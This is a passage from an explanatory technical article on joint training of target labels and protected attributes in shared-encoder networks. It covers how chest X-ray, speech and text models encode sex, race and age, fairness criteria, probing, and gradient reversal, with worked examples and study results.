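# Joint prediction of protected attributes and target labels, and the sensitive information in shared representations

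## Shared encoders, prediction heads and protected attributes

Joint prediction of protected attributes and target labels is a form of multi-task learning in which one neural network learns to predict two things from the same input. The target label, written Y, is the outcome the network's designers care about, such as a diagnosis. The protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic of the person, such as sex, race or age, that law or ethics shields from unfair use. The topic also matters to people who don't want to predict A, because a network trained only on Y usually develops internal features from which another program can predict A. Training on both labels at once can strengthen that information, reveal it or, if the sign of A's gradient is reversed in the shared layers, suppress it.

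For example, a network might read a chest X-ray and estimate the chance of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The target label Y is 1 for patients who have an effusion and 0 otherwise. The hospital also has each patient's sex and self-reported race, but the network never receives either.

### The encoder, the representation and the heads

Such a network has two parts. The encoder, g, passes the image X through many layers of arithmetic and returns a fixed-length list of numbers, Z = g(X). This list is called the representation, the features or the embedding. It holds 1,024 numbers in the main network described in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). None of the numbers has a preassigned meaning, so no number is reserved for fluid or sex, and a doctor would learn nothing from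 reading all 1,024.

The head, h, is small. It multiplies each number in Z by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

R = h(Z) = σ(w·Z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The decision Ŷ is to flag the patient if the score R is above a threshold τ.

Several heads can share one encoder. The chest X-ray network has fourteen outputs, one per condition, all computed from the same Z. A head that predicts sex would add a fifteenth output, with its own weights. A head this simple can only reweight the features in Z, so what it can predict depends almost entirely on what Z contains.

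### How training changes the weights

At the start the head's weights are random and the scores are useless. Training needs a number for how wrong a score is, and that number is the loss. For a yes/no label the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[Y log R + (1 − Y) log(1 − R)]

For a patient with an effusion, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

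The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this over many batches of images. For the head above, the gradient is (R − Y)Z. Suppose Z had only two numbers, (2, 1), with weights (0.5, −1) and b fixed at 0. The weighted sum is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the patient has an effusion, the gradient is −0.5 × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5), and a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.6, −0.95). The score rises to 0.56 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

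The encoder's weights change in the same way. The loss also has a slope with respect to Z, (R − Y)w, and backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry that slope back through every layer of the encoder. The encoder therefore changes only in response to the heads whose gradients reach it. A disease loss contains no term for A, so it rewards or penalises information about sex in Z only where that information changes the disease score.

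### Multi-task learning

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, defined the method as training several related tasks in parallel on a shared representation, so that what the network learns for one can help with the others. The commonest design, hard parameter sharing, is the one above: one encoder, with a separate head for each task. (In soft sharing, as *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains, each task keeps its own set of parameters and some mechanism passes features between them.) Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses,

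w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_T L_T

where each weight sets how much its task counts. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) uses this design for a network with heads for age, gender, income and number of children, all of which update the shared layers.

In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana attributed the benefit of training on an extra task to the summing of gradients from different tasks at the shared layer. In his example, one task is "B or F" and another is "not-B or F", where F is a feature that is hard to learn. When B is true, the answer to "B or F" is yes regardless of F, so the first task teaches the network nothing about F. The same holds for the second task when B is false. A network trained on both tasks therefore gets information about F from every case, without needing additional cases.

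Sharing a representation across tasks also reduces the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the training data. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a representation that has to serve several tasks cannot be tailored to the noise in one of them. In *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024) add that joint training saves computation and storage.

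The extra labels are needed only during training. In Caruana's medical example, a network estimates how dangerous a case of pneumonia is before the patient enters hospital. The most informative lab tests happen after admission, so the network can't use them as inputs, but it can be trained to predict them as extra outputs because past patients' results are on file. Similarly, a hospital training a model with an attribute head needs to know each patient's sex, but a hospital that later runs the model does not. Its engineers can delete the attribute head, although the encoder will retain the changes that the head's gradient made during training.

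### AUROC and decision thresholds

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a score predicts something such as disease or sex. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that, of five patients, two have an effusion and score 0.9 and 0.4, while the three without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has an effusion with one who doesn't. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three scores from patients without an effusion, and 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

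That calculation didn't use a threshold. With the threshold τ at 0.5, the model correctly flags one of the two sick patients, so its true positive rate (or sensitivity) is 50%. It wrongly flags one of the three healthy patients, so its false positive rate is 33%. The false negative rate, the share of sick patients it misses, is also 50%.

Suppose those five patients are men, and five women get half the men's scores: 0.45 and 0.2 for the sick, and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for the healthy. The women rank in the same order as the men, so their AUROC is also 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model misses both sick women. Groups with equal AUROC can therefore receive very unequal care, which is why *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate between groups, using one threshold for everyone.

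### Three fairness criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fair prediction, which the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reduces to three. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

- **Independence**, R ⊥ A. Scores have the same distribution in every group. For yes/no decisions, the model flags the same share of each group: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). Another name is demographic parity.
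- **Separation**, R ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the disease, scores have the same distribution in every group, and likewise among people without it. For decisions this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, also known as equalized odds.
- **Sufficiency**, Y ⊥ A | R. A given score goes with the same chance of disease whichever group the patient belongs to. For decisions, a flag is equally trustworthy in each group, and so is the absence of one.

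They conflict as soon as the disease is commoner in one group. Here is a made-up classifier with identical error rates in two groups of 1,000:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of the group flagged | 31% | 17% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 77% | 47% |

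Separation holds, but independence fails because the model flags 31% of one group and 17% of the other. Sufficiency also fails, since a flag in Group 2 is wrong more often than it is right. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. *Classification* proves that when Y depends on A, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold, and that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold for any yes/no classifier that produces false positives. Independence and separation also exclude each other if the label is yes/no and the score has any predictive value. The best possible score, the true probability of disease given the image, satisfies sufficiency but generally violates separation.

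Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, observe that a perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y in every case, satisfies both separation and sufficiency but also reproduces any unfairness in the labels. If doctors had recorded effusions less reliably in Black patients, a perfect classifier would reproduce their omissions and still meet both criteria.

### Why leaving A out of the inputs does not keep it out of Z

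The obvious precaution is to withhold A from the network, which is usually called fairness through unawareness. The designers in the X-ray example have already done this, and it achieves little. The standard counterexample is the American ZIP code. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) notes that deleting ethnicity from a dataset does not remove its correlation with where people live.

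An image contains thousands of slight correlations that together can reveal a protected attribute, even without an obvious proxy such as a ZIP code. If a measurement follows a bell curve in two equally large groups of men and women, and the group means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess of sex from that measurement is right 54% of the time. With n such measurements that vary independently, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 84% for a hundred measurements and 98% for four hundred. Real measurements overlap in the information they carry, so accuracy rises more slowly, but sex can still be predictable when no single measurement is a strong marker of it.

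The encoder's layers do not necessarily filter the information out either. Cerrato and colleagues prove that if every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, Z contains exactly as much information about A as X did. The proof does not cover common layers that set negative numbers to zero, because they can map different inputs to the same output. Even so, the disease loss does not specifically train these layers to produce the same outputs for men and women.

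The label itself can also carry information about A. In the table above, someone who knew only whether each patient was sick could guess "Group 1" for the sick and "Group 2" for the healthy and be right for 1,200 of the 2,000 patients. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, conclude that where prevalence differs between groups, accurate predictions reveal group membership to some degree, and so must any representation that produces them.

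### Encoding, use and unequal performance

A network can tell men from women without discriminating against either. Inferring discrimination from that ability combines three claims, each of which can be true without the next.

Z *encodes* A if A can be predicted from Z better than chance, meaning that Z and A are not independent. To test for this, an auditor freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor, called a probe, to recover A from Z. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) add in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that whether Z encodes A depends on the dataset as well as the model. For example, the same encoder may separate the sexes clearly among one hospital's patients and poorly among another's.

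*Use* means that the disease prediction depends on the encoded attribute. The head's only input is Z, so it can use an attribute only if Z encodes it, but Z can also encode an attribute that the head does not use. Suppose Z again has two unrelated numbers, the first tracking fluid and the second tracking sex perfectly. A disease head with weights (1, 0) ignores the second number. A probe would recover sex every time, yet changing the second number would not change the disease score. Glocker and colleagues make this point about real networks, calling successful recovery a necessary but not a sufficient condition for use. A higher average score for men does not establish use either, since men may have more effusions. Testing for use requires changing the attribute information and checking whether the disease prediction changes. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026), for instance, defines reliance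 on demographics as the loss of disease AUROC after removing the demographic information that a linear predictor can read from the features.

*Unequal performance* means that the model makes more errors, or different kinds of errors, in some groups than in others. An auditor can measure it from the model's scores, the true labels and the attribute records, without access to the network's internals. One common measure is the gap in false negative rates between a group g and a reference group r, FNR_g − FNR_r. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) also compares how often the model wrongly gives patients with disease a "No Finding" result across groups.

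A performance gap between groups is poor evidence that a model uses a protected attribute. Petersen and colleagues note that breast or fat tissue can obscure a recording, which makes the same disease harder to detect in one group even for a model that takes no account of sex. A model can also use information about a protected attribute without producing a gap. For example, a prediction head that allowed for breast tissue when judging a shadow would be using information related to sex, and might miss fewer sick women as a result. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) similarly cautions that, for tissue slides, neither predictable demographics nor a performance disparity establishes that a model uses demographic information.

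Error rates can differ between groups even if Z encodes nothing about A. If Z were independent of A, every score computed from Z would be too, and the model would satisfy independence. But with 300 sick patients in one group and 100 in the other, any model that flags equal shares of both groups and predicts better than chance must have different error rates for them.

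## Why features learned for one task also predict demographics

A network trained only to find fluid in the lungs can learn features that reveal a patient's sex for several reasons, and usually more than one applies. The disease may be more common in one sex. The X-ray shows the patient's sex, and features learned for one purpose are often general enough to preserve that information. The encoder may have been pretrained on millions of other images. The disease loss also doesn't penalise the network for keeping information it doesn't need.

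### Correlation in the data

As in the earlier table of two patient groups, Y alone reveals something about A when the disease is commoner in one group. For a yes/no label and two groups, guessing A from Y gives

AUROC = ½ + ½ |P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)|

where a tied pair counts as half. The disease rates in that table, 30% and 10%, give 0.60, so a probe on features that predict the disease perfectly can reach at least that.

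In practice, target labels are weak predictors of demographics. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tried to predict patients' self-reported race from diagnostic labels alone in two large chest X-ray collections. The AUROC was at most 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. Probes on image features do much better, so the labels explain only a small part of what the probes recover.

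A more detailed target can contain more demographic information. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that summarises hospital stays. A classifier trained on the human-written summaries identified the patient's recorded race from five categories 29.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that imitates those summaries well will probably reproduce some of the same clues to race.

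Features also encode things other than Y, and A may be correlated with those. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested this with heart ultrasound videos. They trained networks to distinguish White from non-White patients and varied the correlation between race and sex in the data. At a setting of 50%, each racial group was half men. At 80%, four-fifths of the White patients were men and four-fifths of the others were women. At 100%, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, splitting patients at 65. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across these settings, and its highest values matched the AUROC for predicting sex or age directly. Tying sex or age to race in the same way barely changed the AUROC for sex (0.81 to 0.83) or age (0.80 to 0.84).

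These networks were trained to predict race directly, so the experiment doesn't measure what a disease network encodes. But the same mechanism applies to a probe. If Z encodes sex, a probe for race can use any correlation between sex and race in the auditor's dataset, even if the encoder's training data had no such correlation.

The correlated property can come from the recording rather than the person. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026), a nine-way accent classifier averaged 0.36 recall per class when the microphones matched and 0.27 when they didn't (guessing would give 0.11). Part of the apparent accent signal therefore came from the recording equipment.

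Fine-tuning on data in which the target label correlates with a demographic attribute can make a model's output correlate more strongly with that attribute. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, to detect glaucoma in a dataset of 420 eyes whose healthy controls were younger than the patients. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, although the AUROC for glaucoma barely changed. In a dataset of 6,713 photographs with a weaker age difference, the same procedure raised the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. The datasets differ in both size and confounding, so Sharma could not tell which explained the smaller increase.

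### Attribute information in the input

An encoder can only preserve information that is in its input. Sex and age unsurprisingly show in a chest X-ray, but radiologists generally believed that race did not. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race directly and reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays. Networks trained on one hospital system's images still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on another's. The AUROC was up to 0.96 on chest CT, about 0.9 on X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 on mammograms.

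They then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Differences in disease, age or sex did not explain the result either, because race prediction worked about as well among patients with no disease finding (0.91 to 0.95, depending on the group) and was similar across age groups and between men and women. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible.

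Damaging the images didn't remove the information either:

- Above a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels the AUROC stayed over 0.95, and it was still better than chance at 4 × 4.
- Added noise left 0.74 to 0.80, and blurring left 0.64 to 0.72.
- A filter that kept only fine texture preserved high performance even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.
- In most cases one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

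This is strong evidence that the signal is spread widely over the image, but weaker evidence about what the signal consists of. A factor that gives an AUROC of 0.55 alone can still contribute, and an image records body build in far more detail than a body-mass index does. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of such factors could be partly responsible, which fits the earlier calculation in which a few hundred slight differences add up to near-certainty. One of their results also suggests that disease contributes, since the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.97 after training on a dataset with equal disease distribution. However, balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the AUROC may have been lower because the network had less to learn from.

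Duffy and colleagues are more sceptical. Their ultrasound networks, trained on Stanford patients, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 there and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored 0.54 to 0.60. A list of each patient's other illnesses, with no image, gave 0.62. They conclude that most of the performance on race could come from confounders, whereas sex and age have well-documented effects on the heart. They couldn't test whether the same is true of X-rays. Accurate prediction at a second hospital does not rule out confounding, because a confounder common to American hospitals would be present at both. The distinction matters less for an audit than it seems to, because a probe recovers race from Z in either case.

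Inputs other than images can also reveal demographics. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### General features preserve it

Gichoya and colleagues showed that medical images contain information about race, but not whether a network trained for another task would retain it. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes chest X-ray models that MIT researchers trained only to detect fluid, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The models could also predict sex, race and age.

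The classic experiments are older and mostly not medical. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) coined the term "overlearning" for when a model learns to recognise attributes that are not part of its objective. They trained networks on seven tasks, took the features from the last layer before the output, and trained a second network to infer a different attribute from them. In the table, "guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

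| Dataset | Target task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | From features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | Gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Health (medical records) | Mortality index | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | Indoor or outdoor | Scene type | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Twitter (posts) | Author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
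| Yelp (reviews) | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| PIPA (photographs) | Identity | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Song and Shmatikov argued that correlation between target and attribute couldn't explain why features learned for one also predict the other. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and reported values between 0.03 and 0.15. Some of these values are too low. In FaceScrub, a person's identity determines the gender label, so the usual formula gives V = 1, not the reported 0.044. Scene type likewise determines the indoor or outdoor label, so V should also be 1 there, but they reported 0.052. Both figures are close to what the formula gives if it uses the larger number of categories instead of the smaller (1/√499 for 500 people and 1/√364 for 365 scenes).

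The error barely weakens the argument. Knowing someone's gender only halves a list of 500 people, which is far from enough to name the right person a third of the time. For race and gender, the same correction would raise V from 0.035 to about 0.07 at most, which is still very low.

In their cleanest test, they removed the correlation altogether by training each gender classifier on faces of a single race. They then inferred race from the classifiers' features for White, Black, Asian and Indian test faces. Accuracy was 62.0% for the classifiers trained only on White or only on Black faces, 60.9% for Asian and 60.8% for Indian, compared with 62.2% for the classifier trained on all races. The features learned for gender differed between races even though these networks had no examples from which to learn a racial distinction.

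Song and Shmatikov also re-purposed the trained networks to predict the sensitive attribute. For images and text, they kept the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, attached new final layers, and trained the result on a small dataset, 2% to 10% the size of the original. Compared with a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset, the re-purposed network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying people in FaceScrub and 7 to 13 points more accurate at identifying Twitter authors. For race in UTKFace, it was 0.3 to 4.7 points more accurate. On the medical records, re-purposing reduced accuracy in three of five trials, although Song and Shmatikov write that it always helped.

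Comparing layers suggests why the features transfer. A network trained on gender and another trained on the sensitive attribute developed very similar early layers, and did so very early in training. Early layers of image networks typically respond to edges, textures and colours, which are useful for both tasks. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied training data encourages such general features. In support, they trained gender classifiers on equal numbers of images of 50 or 500 people, and the 500-person classifier moved further from its random starting point. That shows that varied data changes the features more, but not that the extra change is what encodes identity. (Attempts to train the attributes out of the features usually reduced accuracy on the target or left much of the information in place.)

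### Pretraining on broad data

Few medical networks are now trained from scratch. Developers often start with a foundation model, an encoder pretrained on a large and varied dataset for adaptation to many tasks. They commonly freeze the encoder and train only a small head, so Z contains whatever features the encoder learned in pretraining.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a chest X-ray foundation model with an ordinary disease network trained on CheXpert. The foundation model's developers had trained it first on natural images and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, teaching it to separate abnormal images from normal ones. For 3,000 patients, resampled to balance race, age and disease, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions in which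 each network's features varied most. The first three directions mainly tracked disease. In each direction, the researchers compared men with women and each pair of three racial groups, for a total of twelve comparisons. Differences were significant in ten comparisons for the foundation model and in four for the disease network, all four between racial groups. The three directions held 37% of the variation in the foundation model's features and 53% in the disease network's, so more of the foundation model's variation could reflect information unrelated to disease.

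Disease detectors built on the frozen foundation model also performed less evenly across patient groups. Their performance, measured as true positive rate minus false positive rate, was 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients when the target was pleural effusion, and 6.8% to 7.8% below average for women when the target was "no finding".

Pretraining in general does not explain the contrast, since the disease network was also pretrained on natural images. The two models differed in their later training data and labels, and only the disease network had its whole encoder fine-tuned on CheXpert. The foundation model's developers released it only through an interface that returns features and gave little detail about the training data, and Glocker and colleagues could not trace the origin of the bias. They predicted that models trained without any labels would have similar problems, because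 such training places images that look alike close together.

Later work bears this out. Askari and Golnari trained linear probes on three frozen encoders, using X-rays of 15,000 CheXpert patients, and got these AUROCs:

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images and captions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | Natural images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
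| RAD-DINO | Natural images, then chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose encoder, yet a linear probe recovers sex from its features almost perfectly. Features can evidently encode demographics without medical pretraining, although such pretraining can add demographic information. RAD-DINO began as a copy of DINOv2 and then trained on unlabelled chest X-rays, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of that training. In Sharma's tests on a different X-ray collection, a linear probe on DINOv2 accounted for 71% of the variation in patients' ages, compared with 85% for RAD-DINO. The AUROC for sex was above 0.99 with both. RAD-DINO's pretraining had included images from both collections, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar data.

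Some attributes are easier to predict from a model's features than others. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined models that, like BiomedCLIP, learn by matching images to text. Simple classifiers predicted sex and age from the features of every model. Race was harder to predict. Comparing each patient with their nearest neighbours in feature space gave results close to chance for almost every model. Linear probes also failed on some models, but a small neural network succeeded.

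### Nothing in the target loss rewards discarding it

The encoder changes only in response to the gradients that reach it through the heads. With fourteen disease outputs, the gradient at Z is

∂L/∂Z = (R₁ − Y₁)w₁ + … + (R₁₄ − Y₁₄)w₁₄

where w₁ to w₁₄ are the weight lists of the fourteen outputs. If Z holds 1,024 numbers, the gradient for any image is a mixture of only fourteen directions. At a given step, the loss is indifferent to small changes in the other 1,010 or more. Information about sex that lies there neither raises nor lowers the loss.

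Training can still disturb information about sex by accident, even if the disease score doesn't depend on it, because a step that improves the score changes encoder weights that affect many features at once. The fourteen directions themselves also move during training. The argument explains why training doesn't systematically remove A, but not how A got into the features.

Speech recognition is a good test because its target, the transcript, is the same whoever says the sentence. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) applied linear probes to every layer of three frozen speech recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. They measured macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. At the best layer, the probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 for sex (chance 0.50), 0.54 to 0.70 for accent (chance 0.19) and 0.35 to 0.40 for age group (chance 0.20).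 The recognisers were trained with quite different objectives, so no single objective explains the results.

Other speech studies found similar results. The accent study with the mismatched microphones also recovered sex from Whisper with 99% accuracy, averaged over the sexes, and age to within 4.4 years. Always guessing the same age would have been off by about 7 years, since most speakers were in their twenties. *VoxKnesset* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy for gender on Hebrew speech using another encoder, WavLM.

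Later layers do not filter out all the demographic information. Sex was easiest to predict from the middle layers of all three recognisers, between layers 9 and 12 of 24, which suggests that later layers lose some of it. But *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found gender and accent in Whisper's encoder and reports that such attributes stay accessible in the layers after they first appear.

The same effect appears in text, but it is weaker. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B clinical notes with no race field and probed the state from which the model would begin writing its summary. A small neural network predicted recorded race from this state with 23.6% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. After fine-tuning on summaries alone, accuracy was 21.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning removed any information about race. Averaging the states for every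 word in the prompt raised a linear probe's accuracy to about 32%. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging combines clues scattered through the note.

### Which causes the experiments can separate

Correlation between A and Y in the training data is the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can remove it by choosing the data. The single-race classifiers show that features can encode A without this correlation. How much the correlation adds depends on the attribute and the type of input. It apparently adds a great deal for race in heart ultrasound and little for sex in almost any type of input.

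Pretraining isn't necessary either. Song and Shmatikov's face classifiers were small networks trained only on face images, and they still revealed race. DINOv2 and RAD-DINO show that pretraining changes how much a probe can recover, but it can only preserve information already in the input or make it easier to recover. A probe can predict race to some degree even from the features of an untrained network.

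The effects of general features and of a loss with no term for A are much harder to tell apart, because both were present in all these experiments. A network might keep information about sex because the loss doesn't penalise it, or because it helps with the task. For example, men's and women's voices differ in pitch and resonance, so a speech recogniser that encodes the speaker's sex may identify vowels more accurately. High probe accuracy is consistent with both explanations. Separating them requires adding a term for A to the loss.

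## Training the target and the attribute together

To add such a term, engineers attach an attribute head to the shared encoder and choose a gradient scale, s, which sets how strongly that head's gradient changes the encoder. The effect on the target predictions depends on how closely the two tasks are related.

### The joint update

Let θ be the encoder's weights, w_Y the disease head's, w_A the attribute head's and η the step size. Each training step makes three changes:

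θ ← θ − η(∇L_Y + s∇L_A)

w_Y ← w_Y − η∇L_Y

w_A ← w_A − η∇L_A

L_Y and L_A are the two losses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights that line updates. In code, the scale is usually implemented as a small layer between Z and the attribute head. It passes Z on unchanged and multiplies the gradient by s during backpropagation.

If s is positive, training updates the encoder to lower both losses, so sex becomes easier to predict from its features. If s is zero, the encoder trains exactly as it would without an attribute head, and the head is a probe trained alongside the encoder instead of afterwards. If s is negative, training updates the encoder to raise the attribute loss while still updating the head to lower it. This is gradient reversal, a method of removing an attribute during training.

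The gradient scale s doesn't appear in the attribute head's own update, whereas an ordinary loss weight would multiply the head's gradient too. With a weight of −1 on the whole attribute loss, the head would learn to give wrong answers. But a head that labels every man a woman and every woman a man still reveals sex perfectly, since anyone can swap its answers. The encoder learns to hide sex only if the head is trained to predict it as accurately as possible.

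In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the scale, s. They trained chest X-ray networks to detect effusions with an age head attached, using 25 values of s and five random starting points for each. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on it to predict age. For networks trained only on effusions, the probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average. At large positive scales the error approached 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only on age. At large negative scales it approached 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age for everyone. A linear probe could therefore recover much less age information from the networks trained only on effusions than the X-rays contain.

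### When one task's gradient helps the other

Suppose the encoder had only two weights and the gradient of the disease loss were (2, 1). For a step small enough that the slopes barely change, the changes in the two losses due to the encoder are approximately

ΔL_Y ≈ −η(|∇L_Y|² + s ∇L_Y·∇L_A)

ΔL_A ≈ −η(∇L_Y·∇L_A + s|∇L_A|²)

The dot product ∇L_Y·∇L_A determines how the tasks affect each other. Dividing it by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table compares two possible gradients for the sex loss, with a step size of 0.1.

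| Sex gradient | Cosine with (2, 1) | s | Combined gradient | Change in disease loss | Change in sex loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 | (1, 3) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | −1 | (3, −1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1 | (3, 3) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 | (2, 1) | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | −1 | (1, −1) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

With perpendicular gradients, the disease loss falls by 0.5 whatever the scale s, so engineers could strengthen or suppress the sex information in the representation without immediately harming the disease task. With a cosine of 0.8, a step that improves one task also improves the other. At s = 0 the sex loss still falls by 0.4, because features that help detect the disease also help the sex head predict sex. Reversing the sex gradient in this case cancels four-fifths of the progress on disease.

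The cosine between the two tasks' gradients can change during training, so an auxiliary task that helps the main task at first can later hinder it. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, raising θ lowers both losses, and the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, raising θ lowers the main loss but increases the auxiliary loss, and the cosine is −1.

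They proposed leaving the auxiliary gradient out of the encoder's update whenever its cosine with the main gradient is negative. They proved that with small enough steps this still reaches a local minimum of the main loss, though not necessarily any faster. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained networks to recognise two classes at once. Similar classes, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, had higher cosines than dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, whose cosines were mostly negative. Joint training on dissimilar classes gave worse results than training on one class alone. Their rule matched single-class training only after about 15,000 steps, partly because cosines estimated from small batches are noisy.

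A cosine of 1 isn't ideal either. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) points out that an auxiliary task with that cosine teaches the same features as the main task and adds nothing new. In the example above, such a task would only make the step longer. Measured cosines tend to be low. *MTV* (2026), which trained one image encoder on several objectives, found average cosines between 0.14 and 0.27, and the gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of batches.

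Two tasks can interfere with each other even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness were nearly perpendicular, yet joint training could make hardness predictions much worse. The share of variation in hardness that the model explained fell from 87% with 5,000 resistivity samples to 67% with about 52,000. The calculation for a single step doesn't include how that step changes the next gradient, and these effects can accumulate over thousands of steps, especially when one task has far more data.

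Missing attribute records can also distort comparisons between the two tasks' gradients. According to *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), the cosine between two tasks' gradients measures the relationship between the tasks only if both gradients come from the same examples. Otherwise it partly reflects differences between the examples. A hospital that has disease labels for all its patients but race for only some should therefore compare the gradients on patients with both recorded.

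### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

The same question arises for features that are already trained. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the journal version of their 2021 paper, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use coloured shapes to distinguish three cases, which also apply to disease and sex. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, vary independently.

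The tasks might share no features, with disease depending only on x₁ and sex only on x₂. An encoder trained to predict disease needs only x₁, and a probe can't predict sex from that feature.

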